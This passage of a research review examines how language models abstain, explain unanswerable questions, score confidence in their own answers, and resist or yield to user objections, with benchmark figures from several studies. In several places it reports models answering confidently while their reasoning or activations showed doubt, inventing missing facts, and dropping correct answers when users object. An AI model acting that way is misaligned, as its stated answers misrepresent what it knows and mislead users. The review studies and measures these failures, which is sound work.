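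The understanding score fell only slightly for futuristic questions, which a model can often spot from a date, but it fell by two thirds for ambiguous ones. On incorrect questions, understanding barely changed from the untrained model's 0.83 while helpfulness rose from 0.85 to 1.30, so the replies seem to have become more useful without showing much more grasp of the error. Deng and colleagues conclude that the model sometimes gives an honest answer without accurately understanding the question. The worry that the model learns only the form of an explanation therefore looks justified for ambiguous and incorrect questions, though 40 replies per class is a small sample.

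Changing one thing at a time would give better evidence. If the question is corrected to ask which fruit is on the trophy, the model should stop objecting and answer. The test sets contain such pairs, but Deng and colleagues do not report how often a model both explained the faulty question and answered the answerable one. A tester could also name the wrong class in the prompt. A model that recognises the real fault should disagree, as happened when the prompt called the answerable Bartoli question incomplete. A model that has learned only the form of an explanation would probably invent a fault to fit the named class.

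A more natural test for ambiguous questions is whether the model can ask the user for the right missing detail. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that Deng and Chua co-wrote, tests this with about 12,000 queries. Many are much closer to real requests than Self-Align's puns are. For example, "How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?" needs a year. The best of the five models, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), told ambiguous from clear queries with 54 per cent accuracy, when guessing would give about 50. Smaller models called most queries ambiguous, including the clear ones. Human raters found only about half of ChatGPT's clarifying questions helpful. When the query lacked a detail such as a time or place, just over half of the failed questions asked about the wrong thing. These models are now old, but the test design is still useful because it separates saying that a question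 is ambiguous from identifying what is ambiguous about it.

### Reasoning models that notice the flaw and still answer

Self-Align might teach a model to object to a question without recognising what is wrong with it. Researchers have found reasoning models that do the reverse, recognising the problem but answering anyway.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Across AbstentionBench's 20 datasets, the extra training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training concentrates on. Some of these test questions are word problems with everything before the final question removed, so the numbers are missing. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. Raising one model's reasoning limit from 512 tokens to 4,096 improved its accuracy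 on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse.

The models' written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding only correct answers in training teaches models to sound definite, and the BARREL experiment with equal rewards supports this explanation. Kirichenko's team tested models from 2024 and early 2025, but the problem was still present in 2026, when GPT-6 Sol scored low on the unanswerable medical questions.

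Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked directly for recognition that a question is unanswerable. They gave five reasoning models impossible mathematics problems, with a prompt that invited them to say "I don't know" and give a reason. One problem used an undefined operation, ⊗. Abstention ranged from 17 per cent for the weakest model to 54 per cent for the strongest. When the models did not abstain, they either made up the missing information, in one case a handling charge of $9.99, or repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens.

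To test whether the models had detected the flaw, Liu and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict whether the problem is solvable. The probes' accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and ended above 80 per cent for most models. The researchers also interrupted models that had failed to abstain and asked them why the problem was unanswerable. The explanations were often correct.

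The second result is weaker than it looks, because the request reveals that the problem is unanswerable. The probes avoid this difficulty, but a classifier may extract information that the model doesn't use.

A third result is more convincing. Liu and colleagues monitored the models' activations during reasoning and intervened to encourage abstention when these indicated an unanswerable problem. They also checked whether the stated reason was correct. For one 7-billion-parameter model, abstention rose from 21 to 74 per cent, and abstention with a correct reason rose from 19 to 62 per cent. About four fifths of the added abstentions came with the right reason, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by only two or three points. A model that had only learned to say "I don't know" more often would not have produced these results. The models seem to have already recognised many of the unanswerable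 problems but needed the intervention to act on that recognition.

Nobody has reported the equivalent test for Self-Align's models, so it is unclear how many of their correct objections rest on a similar internal signal. The same question applies to BARREL. Yang and colleagues sorted the questions into known and unknown, then had GPT-4 write the sample reasoning. The trained model's final reply is just "I don't know", and its reasons appear only in the working. When asked the colour of the liqueur Parfait d'Amour, it considers red, blue and green, finds no evidence for any of them, and replies "I don't know". The reinforcement learning rewarded only the final reply and never checked the reasons, so the working may only resemble careful self-examination.

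### How users respond to refusals

People may not reward a model for refusing, even when refusing is right. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with correct answers, false answers and, for most participants, either two or four refusals. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals. They rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so they weren't simply fooled.

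When refusals were rare, explaining them raised participants' satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale of 1 to 5. With four refusals, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. The refusals did not make participants trust the system's other answers more, and they lowered its overall rating only among participants with a strong need for definite answers.

These explanations were much less detailed than Self-Align's. They said only that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information, and the questions did have answers. Telling someone that the Wimbledon trophy has a fruit on top is close to answering the question, so people would probably prefer that kind of explanation.

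The explanations in this study also didn't reflect any model's actual state, because the researchers had assigned them, but they still made rare refusals more satisfying. User ratings therefore can't show whether an explanation is genuine. A developer who trains a model on them may teach it to give reasons that sound good, or to guess instead of refusing. Nahar and colleagues recommend measuring user satisfaction separately from whether answers are correct and refusals are appropriate.

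## How a model can check its own answers

Most questions do have answers, and the main risk is that the model gives a wrong one. A small model asked for the governor of Texas in 2003 might name George W. Bush, who had left the post in 2000. The question is valid, so the model has to judge its answer to catch the error. *Think Twice Before Trusting* studies this kind of check, called self-detection. The model scores its answer, and a low score is a reason to withhold the answer or look it up.

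### Over-trust and two older methods

One older method, self-consistency, asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness, and counts how often the original answer comes back:

$$c = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here $a$ is the original answer, $a_1$ to $a_D$ are the new samples, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If 27 of 30 samples match, the score is 0.9. Another method, P(True), gives the model its answer and prompts it to judge whether the answer is correct. The score is the share of sampled replies that are "yes".

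Both methods are prone to over-trust, a model's tendency to rate its own wrong answers as reliable. A model that has learned the false claim about Bush will probably repeat it in most samples and then confirm it when asked. Moxin Li and colleagues suspected that this happens partly because both methods examine only answers the model produced itself.

They first tested this idea on film reviews that people had edited as little as possible to reverse the sentiment. The true labels of the original and the edited review are opposite, so if the model gives both the same label, one label must be wrong. With $c_a$ for the confidence in the original label, $c_e$ for the confidence in the edited review's label, and two possible labels, the new score for the original label is

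$$\text{different labels: } \frac{c_a + c_e}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{same label: } \frac{c_a + (1 - c_e)}{2}$$

Suppose the model is 0.9 confident about the original and 0.8 confident about the edited version. If the labels match, the score falls to (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55. If they differ, it is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85.

This is a rough rule. If both confidences were accurate and the errors independent, the correct probabilities would be about 0.69 for matching labels and 0.97 for different ones. The formula gives lower scores in both cases, and it reduces the score even when the second review supports the first. That may do little harm with an overconfident model, since its 0.9 was probably too high. The adjusted scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than the unadjusted scores, but few datasets include hand-edited pairs, so the researchers needed a method that works without them.

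### Arguing for every candidate answer

In their main method, the model first writes an argument for each candidate answer, as if that answer were correct. It then reads all the arguments in one prompt and lists its best guesses, with a probability for each. The researchers run this prompt twice, reversing the order of the arguments the second time, and average the two probabilities for the original answer. A question with five candidates takes seven calls to the model, compared with 30 for self-consistency.

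One test question is about how to repair a torn shirt. Both options describe sewing the tear, but the correct one starts with turning the shirt inside out. GPT-3.5 chose the other option with a confidence of 0.7. It then gave that option 0.6 with the arguments in one order and 0.3 with them in the other, for an average of 0.45.

The researchers attribute the fall in the score to the argument for the correct option, which explains that turning the shirt hides the stitches. But in both runs the model preferred whichever option's argument came first. It did the same in their other worked example, about cleaning dog hair off a couch, where the wrong answer's score fell from 0.7 to 0.5. In these two cases the score may have fallen mainly because two opposite biases cancelled out. That could still be useful if a model's preference changes with the order more readily when it lacks the knowledge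 to answer.

### How well the scores separate right from wrong

The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.5, the right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83.3 per cent. Random scores would give 50 per cent. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a model could do well on it even if its stated confidences were all far too high.

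These are the results for GPT-3.5:

| Dataset | Task | Self-consistency | P(True) | Best rival | *Think Twice* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Sentiment of film reviews | 65.5 | 80.1 | 87.7 | 87.9 |
| Flipkart | Sentiment of product reviews | 71.4 | 54.5 | 79.5 | 81.3 |
| SNLI | Whether one sentence supports or contradicts another | 63.3 | 55.4 | 69.0 | 77.9 |
| HANS | Whether one sentence follows from another | 56.0 | 60.8 | 71.9 | 69.9 |
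| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 70.7 | 62.5 | 81.8 | 83.5 |
| PIQA | Practical tasks | 78.6 | 71.9 | 87.9 | 83.4 |

The new method beats both older ones on all six datasets, but it is far ahead of the best competing method only on SNLI. On four of the datasets, that method is CAPE, which averages the model's stated confidence over five versions of the prompt. Each test has 300 questions, and GPT-3.5 got only about 15 of the IMDB questions wrong, so the lead of 0.2 there is not meaningful.

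The researchers also combined their method with others and report that the combinations beat every rival on every dataset. This is true only if one picks the better of the two combinations for each dataset. Adding several prompt versions raised the PIQA score to 90.3 but lowered the Flipkart score to 74.2, and the other combination still scored below CAPE on HANS and PIQA.

Results with other models were weaker. With GLM-4, a Chinese model, the method scored 72.5 on CommonsenseQA, against 83.1 for self-consistency with written reasoning. With Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, it trailed the best competing method on all three datasets tested. The method relies on the model following instructions to argue for a given option, but Gemini often argued for its own choice instead.

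Removing any of three parts of the method lowered its AUROC on SNLI from 77.9. Replacing the arguments for each candidate with ordinary reasoning lowered it to 67.1, showing the model one argument at a time to 68.5, and using a single order to 70.6. Using a single order had the largest effect on IMDB, where the score fell from 87.9 to 75.9, and almost none on CommonsenseQA.

When the researchers withheld the lowest-scoring answers, up to half of the total, the accuracy of the rest rose by roughly 10 to 30 per cent on most datasets and reached 100 per cent on IMDB. However, half of the IMDB set is 150 answers, of which at most about 15 were wrong, so withholding that many also withholds about 135 correct answers.

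The main limit is that all six datasets supply a fixed list of two to five candidate answers. Outside such tests, someone has to find the candidates first. If the only alternative to Bush is Ann Richards, an earlier governor, the model may compare the arguments sensibly and still endorse Bush, because Rick Perry is not among the candidates. In their one open-ended test, on TruthfulQA, the researchers took a second candidate from GLM-4, which goes beyond a model checking itself. The method scored 62.3, against 63.0 for the best rival. A combination reached 64.4, still not far above chance.

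### Keeping a right answer when someone objects

A model may also start with the right answer and drop it when the user disagrees. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), with Chua again as last author, address this in *Aligning Large Language Models for Faithful Integrity Against Opposing Argument*. Their method, AFICE, uses a confidence estimate during training to teach models to keep answers they are confident in and concede on the others.

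The estimate starts from semantic entropy, $SE$, which measures how far a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. It is zero if all the samples mean the same thing and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings. Zhao and colleagues calculated it for a fifth of their questions, then trained a small network to predict it from the model's internal activations. For the remaining questions they needed only the first 60 tokens of each of 20 samples. The confidence in a question $q$ and in a particular answer $a$ is then

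$$C(q) = e^{-0.7\,SE(q)}, \qquad C(q,a) = \hat\rho^{\,0.3}\, C(q)$$

An even split between two meanings gives $C(q) \approx 0.62$. The ratio $\hat\rho$ is 1 if the answer is more probable than every sample, and usually lower otherwise.

Taken literally, the formula for $\hat\rho$ can give a less likely answer a higher ratio, because it adds up log-probabilities, which are negative and grow in size as an answer becomes less likely. Suppose three samples have log-probabilities of −0.3, −0.5 and −1.0. An answer at −1.2 gets a ratio of 1.2 / 3.0 = 0.4, but a much less likely one at −2.4 gets 2.4 / 4.2 = 0.57. This flaw probably had little effect, because few answers will differ that much from the samples.

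During training, the model answers a question, and a simulated user then disagrees, wrongly if the model was right and correctly if it was wrong. The model writes five replies, in order of increasing agreement with the user: holding firm, conceding slightly, staying neutral, leaning towards the user and agreeing fully. If the confidence is in the top third, the first three replies count as good and the last two as bad. In the middle third, the middle three are good and the first and last are bad. In the bottom third, the last three are good and the first two are bad. Each conversation therefore yields six pairs of a good and a bad reply. Direct preference optimisation, a standard training method, then makes the good reply in each pair more likely relative to the bad one.

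AFICE uses the correct answer to decide what the user says, but relies only on the model's confidence to decide which replies count as good. Overconfidence can therefore carry over into training. If all 20 samples agree on the same mistake, AFICE teaches the model to defend it.

Zhao and colleagues tested Vicuna 7B and LLaMA-3 8B in conversations where the model had already given a right or wrong answer and the user argued for the opposite. Their main score averages the two situations, so a model that always gives in would score 0.5. The table therefore shows the results for each situation separately, and how often the model ended up right in both, on GSM8K (school mathematics) and PrOntoQA (logic), before and after training.

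| Model and test | Kept a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer | Right in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, GSM8K | 0.239 → 0.657 | 0.793 → 0.588 | 0.116 → 0.459 |
| Vicuna, PrOntoQA | 0.870 → 1.000 | 0.391 → 0.489 | 0.264 → 0.489 |
| LLaMA-3, GSM8K | 0.198 → 0.304 | 0.957 → 1.000 | 0.155 → 0.304 |
| LLaMA-3, PrOntoQA | 0.013 → 0.723 | 0.993 → 0.782 | 0.007 → 0.505 |

Before training, LLaMA-3 accepted almost every objection on PrOntoQA, whether valid or not. Afterwards it responded correctly to both kinds on about half the questions, an improvement that simply rejecting more objections can't explain. But training also made Vicuna on GSM8K and LLaMA-3 on PrOntoQA less likely to accept a valid correction, and LLaMA-3 still abandoned about 70 per cent of its correct mathematics answers.

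Zhao and colleagues define faithful integrity as a match between a model's confidence and its commitment to an answer. These tests measure whether the final answer is correct. A model that confidently commits to a wrong answer would meet the definition but fail the tests, and the experiments don't show how the trained models behave in that case.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Both methods date from before reasoning models became common. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), with Chua as last author, compared reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Their paper, *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, found that whether a model checks itself while reasoning at length depends on its training.

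Models trained first on examples of long reasoning and then with reinforcement learning became more accurate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.5 per cent on SimpleQA, against 23.8 for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. Models with only one of these stages mostly got worse. A small Xiaomi model trained with reinforcement learning alone fell from 45.4 to 15.5 per cent on TriviaQA, and a LLaMA model trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning fell from 63.2 to 47.2.

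Some wrong answers came from reasoning that went in circles, or from a final answer that contradicted the reasoning. In one case, a model concluded that Freddie Keppard founded the jazz band Red Hot Peppers, but then answered Fred Hager. (The paper lists Keppard as correct, but the founder was Jelly Roll Morton.) These two faults appeared in at most about a fifth of the wrong answers, so they don't explain most errors.

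Yao and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy. They estimated confidence from the agreement among ten sampled answers. The error fell from 0.146 to 0.12 for a model with both training stages, and rose from 0.110 to 0.183 for one trained only by imitation, so incomplete training seems to worsen overconfidence as well as accuracy. A further experiment tried to estimate uncertainty from the models' activations, but it adds little support because nine of its ten reported figures are identical to the TriviaQA accuracies elsewhere in the paper, which suggests a mix-up.

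The study compares models that different companies had already trained on different data and released, so the training stages may not be the cause of the differences in results. It also counts every answer that isn't correct as a hallucination, including "I don't know". It therefore doesn't conflict with AbstentionBench, where reasoning training made models abstain less. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a January 2026 survey, still describes the effect of complete training as debated.

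More recent tests suggest that the amount of reasoning matters less than the kind of model. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about things that do not exist, reasoning models made things up more often than ordinary ones, but a larger reasoning budget did not make them worse. They abstained more often when asked whether the thing existed, and did much worse when asked what it meant or when and where it occurred. In *HalluWorld* (2026), GPT-5.5 hallucinated on 4.8 per cent of items both with reasoning switched off and at the highest setting, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2 to 8.1 per cent.

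### Does a confidence score reflect self-knowledge?

A confidence score can be useful even if the model has no self-knowledge. A model might give low scores to questions that are hard for every model, without any sense of what it in particular knows. Moran and Whiting (2026) tested for this possibility in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. Metacognition is the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. They call it "individuated" if a model can, without first trying to solve a question, judge its own chances better than a shared sense of difficulty would allow.

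Researchers asked 20 models from several companies whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, yes or no, and compared the models in pairs. If the models judge their own abilities accurately, one that says it can answer a question should do better on it than one that says it can't. The average relationship between these judgements and performance was 0.037 for general-knowledge questions and 0.072 for one of the mathematics sets, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among models of similar overall accuracy, even this small effect disappeared, except on that mathematics set.

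The mathematics result had a simpler cause. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often tried to solve it first and based their answer on how that went. That may be a sensible way to answer, but it doesn't show that they could predict beforehand whether they would succeed.

Moran and Whiting also asked selected models the same yes-or-no question 20 times. In six of seven comparisons, the average verdict of all the models predicted a model's success better than that model's own repeated verdicts did. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, AUROC was 75.0 with the average verdict and 62.2 with the model's own verdicts.

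This doesn't refute *Think Twice Before Trusting*, which scores an answer after the model has given it and weighed the alternatives, but it does make the results harder to interpret as self-knowledge. A model could get a good AUROC by recognising hard questions. Comparing each score with other models' scores on the same questions would show whether it does. The distinction matters more for locating a particular model's knowledge boundary than for deciding which answers to withhold. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies that reach opposite conclusions, partly because researchers use "metacognition" for different abilities.

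Even a good confidence signal helps only if the model acts on it sensibly. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) inserted one sentence into a model's reasoning, either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The model then either answered alone or called a tool for help. Across nine open models, the doubtful sentence raised requests for help by a median of 20.6 percentage points compared with the confident one. But only 42 per cent of the changed decisions matched whether the model needed help, two points better than chance. The researchers inserted the doubt whether or not the answer was right, so a model with good self-knowledge should have overruled it when it was misplaced, which these models seldom did.

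### How often leading models guess in 2026

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing directly. The "hallucination rate" in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, is

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 50 per cent. The rate measures what a model does when it lacks the full answer, not how often it is wrong overall.

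Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4 per cent, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11 per cent. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gave a rate of 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gave 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's models had improved sharply earlier in the year, from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on an older set of questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

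A model that declines every question would have a rate of zero, so the rate needs to be read alongside accuracy. The firm also publishes a net score, essentially the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which was 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. Together, the rates and net scores imply that Carbon gives roughly 59 right and 5 wrong answers per 100 questions, while Opus gives more right answers (roughly 65) but also many more wrong ones (roughly 17).

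Differences this large between models of similar ability suggest that training and incentives matter a lot. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages developers to build models that attempt every question. This fits what Yang and colleagues found when they varied the reward for refusing. But a low rate alone doesn't establish good self-knowledge. Carbon left about 36 of every 100 questions unanswered or only partly answered, and the published figures don't show how many of those it would have got right if it had tried.
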